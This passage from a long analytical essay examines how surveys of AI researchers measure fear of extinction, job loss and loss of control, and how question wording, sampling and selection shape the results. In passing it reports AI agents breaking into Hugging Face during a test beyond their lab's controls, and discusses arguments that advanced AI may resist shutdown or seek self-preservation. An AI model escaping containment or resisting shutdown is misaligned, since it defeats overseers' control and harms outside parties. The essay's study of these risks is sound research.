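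This could allow harm even if everyone behaves reasonably. For example, a supplier might test a general model without knowing that a bank will use it to assess loans. The developer who adapts it for the bank assumes that the supplier has tested for bias, and the bank assumes that the developer has, so nobody checks how the finished product treats loan applicants. Gao and colleagues recommend that suppliers provide better documentation and that regulators provide a checklist of specific steps.

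An earlier study found developers passing on responsibility for medical tools too. For *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics*, Nichol, Sankar and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 people at 15 American organisations developing tools to predict, for example, which patients would become seriously ill or return to hospital. They recruited the participants between July 2019 and July 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

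Participants feared that a tool could wrongly label a patient as low-risk and so deny them treatment. Some cited a widely used algorithm that had directed health care away from Black patients. They also mentioned breaches of privacy, doctors losing their skills, staff ignoring alarms because there were too many, and money wasted on tools that might never help anyone.

Some of these developers blamed the technology industry's culture of treating failure as a normal part of innovation. One said that in medicine "you're not allowed to fail with people". Another found the work frightening because a mistake could kill someone, whereas in another industry it might only mean that an Uber didn't arrive. Developers also said hype caused harm by making tools seem ready for use when they were not.

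The developers disagreed about their own responsibility. One participant's team sacrificed some performance so that outsiders could inspect how their tool worked. Others expected doctors to catch their tools' errors, although they described the tools as difficult to understand even for the people who made them. Some looked to regulators, but developers generally knew little about the relevant law. Others argued that the benefits justified the risks. Nichol and colleagues did not design the study to measure how common each attitude was.

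The two studies show in detail which harms product developers recognise in their own work, and how easily preventing them can become no organisation's responsibility. They cannot show that these developers are unafraid of extinction. Nichol and colleagues asked about harms from health-care products, while Gao and colleagues treated superintelligence as outside their subject and steered interviewees back if they went too far off topic.

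### What happened after the researchers answered

People who fear losing control of AI can reply that the UCL survey is out of date. O'Donovan and colleagues published their paper in March 2026, but the researchers it surveyed answered in the summer of 2024, so it can't show what they think now. Tech Brew points out that they answered before reasoning models appeared. It was also about two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Sinha names two triggers for the alarm about AI in September 2026: that breach, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from a research job at Anthropic with a public warning that AI might wipe out humanity before 2030.

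The Hugging Face breach is also a problem for the theory of AI as a normal technology. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that controlling AI without aligning it did not seem "particularly hard". OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, and the company's controls failed to contain them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that testing an agent is already a form of deployment, and that people discovered the breach and responded, as a resilient society should. But the breach shows that a lab's internal work can harm outsiders before any customer has bought the product.

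Predictions about everyday harms have not been reliable either. Misinformation was the most common choice when UCL's respondents picked negative effects from a list, but Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. Most observers had also failed to foresee the harm that chatbots do when they flatter vulnerable users or act as companions. The closest concern in the UCL survey, that people attribute human traits to AI, made up only 0.5% of answers.

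Better AI won't necessarily make everyday harms less common. If the hospital's program is wrong about one patient in ten, its doctors will soon learn to check its scores. If it is wrong about one in a thousand, they may stop checking, and the hospital may use it for many more patients.

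## How the wording of a question changes the fear it finds

AI researchers can look frightened or fairly calm depending on which of two figures a writer quotes. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, only about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry.

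Both figures could describe the same people, because the 5% is a probability and the 3% is a share of respondents. If 100 researchers all thought AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction but worried more about something else, their median probability would be 5%, and the share who put extinction first would be zero.

The published results are compatible in much the same way. On Grace and colleagues' most general question, 47% of respondents gave extinction or a similar disaster at least a 10% chance. If 100 researchers took both surveys and matched both sets of results, 47 would give at least 10%, but only three or four would name existential risk as their main worry. At least 43 would see at least a 10% chance of disaster and still put another worry first. However, nobody has tested this on one group. Grace's team wrote to researchers with papers at leading conferences in October 2023, and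 O'Donovan's wrote to researchers with papers in an online archive in the summer of 2024.

### Four ways to ask about disaster

Katja Grace leads the survey for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, and answers common objections to it in the group's *FAQ*. For the 2023 round, her team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published the year before at five major conferences or in one journal, and found email addresses for 92% of them. The team first offered $50 to one test group and nothing to another. The group offered money responded much more often, so the team paid everyone. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The survey took place less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, and about 15% of the people it reached took part.

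The team gave most questions to only some of the 2,778 respondents, chosen at random, to keep the survey short and to test different wordings. An average of 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, though some readers have thought that people skipped the questions with fewer answers. Random groups of this size should hold nearly the same opinions, so a large difference between their answers probably comes from the wording.

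Each respondent saw one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Everyone also had to estimate the overall impact of machines that outperform people at every task by dividing 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The table combines figures from the published paper and Grace and colleagues' earlier preprint.

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
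|---|---|---|---|---|
| General: AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control: human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Century: AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Overall impact: "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |

Respondents gave the control question a higher probability than the general question, which is inconsistent. If humanity dies out because it can't control AI, then AI advances have caused its extinction, so the control question covers only part of what the general question covers and can't have the higher probability. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between the means less than 1% of the time. A likely explanation is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific story more probable than an abstract outcome because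 it is easier to picture.

The medians make the gap look bigger than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from one to the other when the share answering 10% or more passes half. Here that share rose only from 47% to 51%, but the median doubled.

The overall-impact question had the opposite effect. Almost the same people answered it, and its premise was that machines better than humans at everything would exist, which should, if anything, make disaster more likely. But the mean probability they gave to disaster was only 9%. Having to assign probabilities to four other outcomes may have reminded respondents how many ways the future could go.

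News reports often leave out these differences. Gizmodo wrote that scientists saw a 5% chance of AI becoming "uncontrollable" and wiping out humanity. The median answer to the question about control was 10%, and all three extinction questions also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose power.

AI Impacts argues that the main result holds because the median answer was at least 5% for every version of the question. This reasonably supports the claim that the typical respondent did not rule out disaster, but it gives less support to any exact figure, because respondents answered every version with a percentage.

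Changing the format of a question can change the answers far more. Karger and colleagues (2023) used two formats to ask college graduates how likely extinction from AI was. Some saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered as "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered without this help.

AI Impacts replies that someone who really means 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. It adds that nobody seems to have repeated the result, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or higher numbers than those who haven't. The rounding argument is convincing against the idea that respondents had a tiny number in mind and wrote it down badly, but they may have had no number in mind until someone asked. Trying the "1 in X" format on AI researchers would help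 settle this.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Wording also changes how soon a feared development seems likely. Grace and colleagues asked one group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked another group the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks, but not until 2116 for occupations.

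The questions about tasks and occupations "got very different answers", according to AI Impacts' own summary of the results. An occupation is made up of tasks, as when a surgeon examines patients, plans operations, cuts, stitches and talks to families. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do the surgeon's whole job, so the two dates should be close together.

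Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differed. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who saw the occupations question had first estimated when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, shop assistant and AI researcher could be automated, as well as a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Some may also have estimated when employers would replace people, although both questions told them to consider only what was technically possible.

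Even the way the team asked about dates affected the answers. When it asked in how many years the chance would reach 50%, the combined answer for all tasks was 17 years. When it asked for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years, the answers implied 34 years. The 2047 date gives both formats equal weight.

These opinions date from October 2023 and are not current forecasts, but the gap between the date for tasks and the date for occupations matters to anyone who studies the fear of losing work. A researcher who was 30 at the time of the survey would be 54 in 2047, the date for tasks, so she has reason to fear for her own career if she believes that forecast. The date for occupations is late enough that, if she believes it instead, she has reason to fear only for her descendants' careers.

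Concern about jobs also varies between surveys, though less predictably. Among Grace and colleagues' respondents, 47% were seriously concerned that automation would leave most people "economically powerless". Grace and colleagues compare this with American polls about milder outcomes. In a YouGov poll, 50% were concerned about AI replacing jobs, and in a Harvard–Harris poll, 68% were concerned about mass unemployment. Grace and colleagues suggest that people consider extreme scenarios less likely. But mass unemployment sounds worse than the replacement of jobs, and more people were concerned about it. The polls also had different respondents, so wording may explain little of the gap.

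### A recount of the 3%

The way O’Donovan and colleagues sorted their answers affects the result as much as the wording of a question does. Five of their categories could include a fear of losing control or of a worse catastrophe:

| Category | Share of answers | An answer the team put there |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing that it serves our interests |
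| Existential risk | 3.4% | "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | "I think the most interesting one is AGI" |
| Unspecified safety | 1.6% | AGI is coming and people are not ready for it |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | People eventually lose power as AI becomes more capable |

The total of 12.0% is an upper limit, because one answer could have up to three category labels. If every answer in this group had three of these labels, the group's share of answers would be 4.0%. The real figure is probably nearer the top of this range. The shares for all the published categories add up to about 137%, so the average answer had about 1.4 labels. If answers in this group had the same average, and all their labels came from these five categories, the group would make up about 9% of all answers.

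Either 3% or 12% is defensible, depending on what one counts. O'Donovan and colleagues' 3% leaves out the person who expects humanity to lose power, which is exactly what Grace and colleagues meant by "disempowerment". However, the answer about high-stakes decisions could refer to a bank's loan software. Existential fear is not the main worry of most researchers under any of these totals.

Offering a list has a much larger effect. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked the same people to choose possible negative effects of AI, 77% selected disinformation, according to Tech Brew, but only 8.8% of answers to the open question mentioned misinformation. People can select a harm from a list even if it isn't their main worry.

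### One researcher in both surveys

Suppose an image-recognition researcher receives both surveys. When asked about extinction or disempowerment, she estimates a 50% chance that someone will build machines better than people at everything, and a 20% chance that such machines, if built, would lead to permanent disaster. She multiplies the two and answers 10%.

Then she reads "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and writes "fake news". She is thinking of a fake video her father believed during the last election. She is almost sure there will be more fake videos at the next election, and she knows that research like hers helps people make them.

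| Question | Her answer | Who else answered this way |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 47% answered at least this much |
| Concern about the spread of false information | Extreme | 86% answered "substantial" or "extreme" |
| The one thing that most worries her | Fake news | 8.8% mentioned misinformation |

An AI developer can see a serious chance of catastrophe and also have an everyday worry. Grace and colleagues would record the first, and O'Donovan and colleagues would record the second.

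A developer who sees a 10% chance of losing everything may still worry more about fake videos, which may seem inconsistent. She may worry most about what is close to her and what she can do something about, or she may have invented the 10% on the spot and never thought about it since. Her survey answers would be the same in either case, so they can't show whether a probability reflects a real fear.

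The opposite combination is also possible. A researcher who shared James Koppel's view that even a 1% chance of extinction is too much might write 1% in Grace and colleagues' survey and "extinction" in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey. She would then look calmer than average in the first and more frightened than average in the second.

A badly chosen question can also hide a fear. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked researchers when they expected superintelligence, and about two-thirds answered "more than 25 years". He published the results under a headline saying that experts did not consider it a threat. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about the danger, had also answered "more than 25 years". In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he pointed out that Etzioni had not asked whether superintelligence was a threat.

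A single ambiguous word can also make survey results hard to interpret. Michael and colleagues (2022) asked researchers in language technology whether it was "plausible" that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. Some respondents might call a 5% chance plausible, while others would reserve the word for something much more likely.

### The critics and AI Impacts' replies

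Several AI researchers have accused Grace and colleagues of encouraging alarm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, who read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected that respondents to some questions had to assume machines would one day outperform humans at everything.

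His objection to that assumption applies to the overall-impact question, but not to the three about extinction. The overall-impact question also had the lowest mean and the smallest share of high answers, so the assumption does not seem to have inflated the results. His broader complaint is harder to dismiss, because a question that mentions extinction implies that extinction is worth considering. AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before anything that mentioned extinction. This makes the survey more balanced, but everyone who finished it still had to estimate the probability of a disaster they might never have raised themselves.

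Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without explaining how or when it would happen or what the AI could do. The control question gives a cause and the century question gives a date, but no question gives both. AI Impacts concedes that it can't tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and that the share may be low because some respondents wrote about other disasters. The critics are right on this point, since reporting a 5% chance of extinction overstates what the respondents said.

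In a 2022 tournament, Karger and colleagues asked only about extinction, and only up to 2100. The median estimate was 3% among the tournament's AI experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. These were different and much smaller groups, so the narrower question can't fully explain the lower numbers.

The critics also point to AI Impacts' funders, which include Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism. That movement tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a major threat to humanity. AI Impacts replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. Grace also told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces against the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct.

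Funding is a good reason to examine the questions closely, but it doesn't make the answers false. The team has published its full questionnaire and anonymised data, so sceptics can check both. Funders are more likely to influence which fears surveys measure, because people who think extinction is the most important risk will pay for questions about it. O'Donovan and colleagues also had a point of view. They criticise AI safety research for putting speculative dangers first, and they chose a question that let researchers talk about other concerns.

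Another objection is that the wrong people answered. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics specialist at Hugging Face, noted that Grace and colleagues left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that senior researchers were too busy to reply. Senior researchers did reply less often, but this made little difference. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. The team also found similar opinions at the two conferences it had always covered and the four venues it added in 2023. But none of the new venues specialises in ethics, so this finding doesn't answer her first objection.

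Only 15% of the people invited answered the survey, so those who didn't could in principle change the result greatly. If all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, the true share giving 5% or more would be about 9%, instead of the 58% found among respondents. If all of them would have given 5% or more, it would be about 94%. Neither extreme is believable, but the response rate alone can't rule them out.

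AI Impacts' best evidence against a serious bias comes from respondents who had thought little or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The survey illustrated "very little" with "I can't remember thinking about this". This group's median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. The median was 9% among people who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal". Committed campaigners therefore can't account for the 5%. But this also means that many of the people behind the figure had never studied the question, which supports Dietterich's view that most respondents were not doing a careful risk analysis.

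AI Impacts accepts that the answers are rough guesses but argues that they still matter, because people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. The survey is good evidence against that claim, since many researchers won't rule out extinction, but it is poor evidence of how likely extinction is.

AI Impacts in turn criticizes O’Donovan and colleagues' survey for its response rate of about 4% and its exclusion of a fifth of the completed questionnaires, and calls the choice of people to survey opaque. O’Donovan and colleagues have since explained that they invited authors at random from the archive and used only complete answers from people who had given consent. But they did not pay respondents, and they report no comparison with people who did not respond. Their 3% therefore deserves at least as much caution as the 5%.

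### What a better questionnaire would ask

Researchers could settle much of this dispute by putting both kinds of question to the same people.

| Question | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| What most worries you about AI? | Which fear comes to mind without a prompt |
| Which three harms on this list worry you most? | Whether people who left out a fear lack it or just rank it lower |
| How likely is human extinction from AI by 2050, and by 2100? | How much of the 5% refers to literal extinction |
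| How likely is a permanent loss of human power by the same dates? | How much refers to people surviving without control |
| What would be the most likely cause? | Whether people fear misuse, loss of control or something else |
| How would you divide $100 of public money among these harms? | Whether a high probability affects priorities |
| How sure are you, and how much have you thought about this? | Which numbers are guesses made on the spot |

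The open question should come before any list that could suggest an answer. Half of the respondents could give probabilities as percentages and the other half as "1 in X", with everyday risks for comparison. Everyone should be able to answer "I don't know", because people with no estimate will otherwise invent one or leave the survey. The survey should also include a question about whether respondents work at a frontier lab, because neither team can report lab employees' answers separately.

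AI Impacts suggests offering some of the people who don't reply much more than $50 and checking whether their opinions differ. That would cost more, and extra questions would take more of people's time. The 2023 survey's designers kept it to about 16 minutes by giving each person only some of the questions. They could split the different wordings among respondents in the same way. But each respondent would need to answer the questions about worry, probability and money to show whether the people who give extinction a 10% chance are the same people who are very worried about fake news.

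## Whether people closest to the most capable systems are more afraid

In September 2026, three Anthropic researchers said publicly that the people who build AI are afraid of it. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, wrote that they "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing AI systems, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

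If lab staff are more afraid than other developers, one possible explanation is that they know more, because they see models that nobody outside has seen. Axios wrote that ignoring them would be reckless for that reason, but acknowledged that outsiders can't check such vague warnings. Other possible explanations are that people who already feared AI chose to work at labs, that lab staff have read more of the arguments for worrying, or that they work among colleagues who treat fear as normal.

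Researchers would need to question the same people before and after they joined a lab to separate these explanations, and nobody seems to have done so. The existing evidence is indirect, and it supports self-selection and company culture better than closeness to the models.

### The claim about seniority

Marks gave no figures and didn't say who counted as senior. Marks works on safety, so the senior colleagues Marks knows best may be safety specialists too.

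The signatures on "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 request for tools to slow AI development, give some support to the claim that people closest to the most capable systems are more afraid. The Decoder lists Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders among the signatories, while only about a tenth of the company's staff signed. thezvi noticed that famous names were over-represented among signatories from all the labs, but thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people. If the organisers approached chief scientists personally and left other staff to hear about it from colleagues, chief scientists would be more likely to sign even if they were no more afraid than the others.

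The more demanding Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind had signed it, but nobody from the three companies' leadership had, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). Leaders may have been afraid and still thought a ban was a bad idea, or bad for their companies, so signatures are a poor test of what Marks said.

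In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, heavily cited researchers were about as likely as others to see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Citations measure academic standing rather than rank inside a company, so Marks could still be right about Anthropic.

Even then, closeness to the systems might not be the cause. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), so at least 82% of the staff had joined in the previous 21 months. Those who joined earlier chose a much smaller company known mainly for its concern about safety, and many of them are presumably senior now. They could be more worried than recent recruits because they were already more worried when they joined.

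### How many employees signed

Andrew Trask's estimates of the share of staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi quotes, use these figures from 28 July 2026:

| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

The LinkedIn figure for Anthropic is probably too high. It exceeds the number in a filing the company made two months later, even though the company was growing fast. If Anthropic grew steadily from the end of 2024, it had between 4,400 and 4,900 employees in late July, and 11% or 12% of them signed. The figures for OpenAI and Google DeepMind may contain similar errors.

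Trask counted signatories by searching the statement's website for each company's name, which could also count mentions in the comments. akrolsmir's copy from the same day has slightly fewer signatories for each company, but the difference barely changes the percentages. Trask gave no estimate for Meta.

Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's, although both companies train some of the most capable models. OpenAI's staff were also closer to the summer's most alarming event, because their company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. If closeness were the main cause of fear, and signing were a good measure of fear, OpenAI's staff should have been at least as likely to sign.

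The companies' recruitment and leadership may explain the gap better. Anthropic has long attracted people who worry about AI, and its chief executive signed the statement, which signaled to employees that signing was safe. But OpenAI's leaders endorsed the statement too. The two companies may also employ different proportions of researchers, salespeople and support staff. Some employees may have been afraid but unwilling to sign, or may not have heard about the statement in time.

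### People who choose to work on the danger

Self-selection is easiest to see among safety specialists. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine were 70% or higher.

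Grace and colleagues' respondents gave a median of 5% when asked a similar question about the next hundred years. They answered in October 2023, so later events may explain some of the difference. Most of it probably arises because the summit was for leaders and prominent thinkers in existential risk. People who thought the risk was tiny would have had little reason to work in that field.

Self-selection alone can make AI safety specialists much more worried than AI researchers in general. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 new researchers, 50 think a catastrophe is likely. Half of those 50 take jobs in AI safety, as do 2% of the other 950, so the safety field gains 25 people who expect a catastrophe and 19 who don't. A survey of these specialists would find that 57% expect a catastrophe, compared with 5% of all the new researchers, even though nobody has changed their mind.

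When asked where their community should direct more or less effort, 43 of the 59 specialists at the summit wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power. On average, the group wanted slightly less work on AI taking over by itself, although those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more. These answers don't show which danger the specialists considered greater, because the question was about changes to current spending and several respondents explained that they had favoured neglected problems.

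One critic complained that the summit's guests came largely from one school of thought and had been given essays promoting work on human takeovers. An organiser replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the essays. Even so, a different group of safety specialists might have given different answers.

Selection could work the same way at frontier labs. Lab researchers told Field and colleagues that people who strongly believe in rapid AI progress often leave universities for the labs. But fear can also drive people out of a lab, as it did Coxon. When the most frightened employees leave, the remaining staff are less afraid on average, even if none of them has changed their mind.

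### Knowing the arguments

Perhaps people worry more once they know the arguments about AI safety, whether or not they have seen a frontier model. Severin Field tested this idea with 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% responded. Two-thirds of the respondents worked in universities, 16% in industry and 9% in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the survey.

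The experts rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are some of the average ratings:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
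| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers stood out on every statement, while people in industry answered much like academics. But the groups were tiny, probably seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry, since the safety researchers' averages are all exact multiples of one-seventh and the industry averages are all multiples of one-fourteenth. Field doesn't say whether any of the 14 worked at a frontier lab.

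Field describes two clusters of opinion. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. They also tend to want AGI sooner. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and want more caution.

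The two camps of experts overlapped, however. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Someone could consistently hold both views if they took the danger seriously but thought the strongest warnings went too far.

Many of the experts didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. Field asked about four terms:

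| Term | Meaning | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise systems more capable than people | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency to seek things such as self-preservation whatever the final goal | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The idea that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 8% |

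People who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some experts may doubt the danger more because they haven't read the research than because they disagree with it.

The link between familiarity with AI safety terms and concern about AI is weak. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 no relationship). Squaring it shows that familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. The seven safety researchers, who know the terms because of their jobs, also affect the result. Judging by their average, none of them thought people could always turn AI off. If they all knew scalable oversight, excluding them would raise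 the share who thought so among people who knew the term from 15% to between 20% and 25%.

An expert can also know an idea without knowing its name. Only a fifth of the sample knew the term "instrumental convergence", but half agreed that advanced AI would develop a drive to preserve itself, which is much of what the term means. Similarly, more than 40% had little or no knowledge of empirical risk minimisation, a standard concept in machine learning theory, but that doesn't show they couldn't build AI.

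Even a strong correlation wouldn't show which came first, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field tried to find out by randomly assigning each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI misuse that didn't mention AGI or extinction.

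Participants became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the choice of text made little difference. One reader objected to arguments like Aschenbrenner's, saying that trends on a graph can't predict the future. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so Field could have missed a modest effect. A few minutes' reading is also very different from years of working on the subject.

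### What researchers said when Vael Gates argued with them

In February and March 2022, nine months before ChatGPT appeared, Vael Gates of Stanford University interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each and tried to persuade them with the main arguments about dangerous AI. In May, Gates published 11 of the conversations in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022) and announced that the other 86 would follow as a formal study. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 of the 97 were chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences, and 83 eventually agreed to share anonymous transcripts.

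The first 11 interviews are not representative of the rest. Five were with mostly senior people whom Gates considered especially useful to talk to about safety, and who had thought about alignment far more than most. One reader of the transcripts remarked that many researchers clearly knew the arguments. Gates replied that most people in the larger group had not heard of AI alignment and had thought little about what might happen 50 or more years ahead. Across all 97 interviews, 76% of participants had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

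Gates asked researchers about two claims, and they were divided on both. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off.

Those who disagreed with the first claim often expected developers to solve alignment in the normal course of their work, or to find faults in testing before release. Some said that perfect alignment wasn't necessary, or that people have conflicting goals too and society copes. The most common objections to the second claim were that nobody would design a system with such an incentive, and that people or other AI systems would be watching it. Seventeen researchers said they were more concerned about misuse.

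The objection about testing looks weaker than it did in 2022, because OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone was considering releasing them. The argument that nobody would design a system to resist being switched off also does not address one part of the claim, that training could produce this behaviour without anyone intending it.

Beliefs about whether AGI would ever be built also mattered. Three-quarters of the researchers said at some point that humanity would eventually build something like AGI, and 22% said it never would. Those who accepted either claim about danger were very likely to expect AGI, but many who expected AGI rejected the claims. Some opinions were not very firm. Nine of the 30 people who said at some point that AGI would never happen also estimated when it might.

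Five or six months later, 51% of those who replied to a follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it. This suggests that a long conversation can change minds when a short text doesn't, and that some developers were calm partly because nobody had presented the arguments to them. However, of the 55 who discussed whether they might work on alignment, only 13 were potentially interested. Others said it wasn't their problem or that they had different skills.

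The effect was probably smaller among researchers generally. The invitation asked about the benefits and risks of AI without mentioning AI safety, which reduced one source of bias, but few people accepted it. Gates admitted that this skewed the sample towards "friendly" people, and thought that an interviewer's warmth affected how open people were, regardless of the quality of the arguments. Participants who enjoyed the conversation, and were paid for it, might have overstated how much it changed their minds.

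### The certainty trough

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie theorised that uncertainty about a technology is fairly high among the people closest to it, lower among those at a middle distance and highest among those furthest away. He called this pattern the "certainty trough". The specialists who produced the figures for a missile's accuracy had doubts because they knew how many assumptions they had made. Officials who were committed to the missile but took no part in testing it trusted the figures. People who opposed the programme or favoured a different weapon trusted them least.

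Frontier-lab researchers and the public seem to be more worried about AI than other AI professionals are. Many lab researchers publicly doubt that they can control what they are building, while the AI experts in Pew's survey were much less worried than the public.

However, this evidence comes from sources that asked different questions, and it includes only those lab researchers who chose to speak out. The theory is also about doubt, which isn't the same as fear. Michael Tontchev of Meta, for example, is afraid because he feels sure that people would lose to a superintelligence.

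Whether MacKenzie's theory fits also depends on what people are uncertain about. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, lab researchers were generally more confident than academics that AI would learn to do AI research, the opposite of what the theory would predict. The theory fits better when the uncertainty is about whether anyone will be able to control such systems. Lab staff may be more confident than other people that AI will become powerful but less confident that it will be safe, and either belief could make them afraid.

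Company culture affects how much of this fear they express. Field and colleagues heard that talk of self-improving AI is welcome at the labs but can get an academic ridiculed. However, Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. Sun noticed that people also sounded less frightened about jobs once she turned on her recorder. Comparing public statements could therefore exaggerate or understate the difference between labs and universities.

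### Missing evidence from the labs and from China

An anonymous survey of lab staff would avoid some of these problems, and one is under way. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, designed it with Coventry University for anyone employed at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. AIWI was still inviting answers in June 2026 and had promised a report, but it doesn't seem to have published any results by early December.

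The AIWI survey may not settle whether people closest to the most capable systems are more afraid. AIWI says the survey asks which concerns staff know of, how their companies deal with them, and what stops people from speaking up. It doesn't mention asking how likely staff think a catastrophe is. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI says it won't compare companies. People with a complaint are also more likely to answer a whistleblowing group. Still, the survey could show how many employees keep their worries to themselves, which an open letter can't.

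There is even less evidence about developers in China. According to the Future of Life Institute, Peng Zhang, the chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai, signed the Superintelligence Statement, but nobody at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud did. Z.ai was the only one of the eight American and Chinese AI companies the institute checked whose leadership had signed. We can infer little from one signature about the views of Z.ai's other staff, and the absence of others could be due to political caution or to the campaign being American.

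Sun's impression that researchers at Chinese labs are eager adds little, because people there may not speak freely about AI's dangers. Neither of the large author surveys reports separate results for staff at Chinese labs. If a survey found that they were much calmer than staff at American labs, despite working on models nearly as capable, this would be further evidence that working on highly capable systems doesn't by itself make people afraid.

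## Whether the fears have grown since 2016, and what moved them

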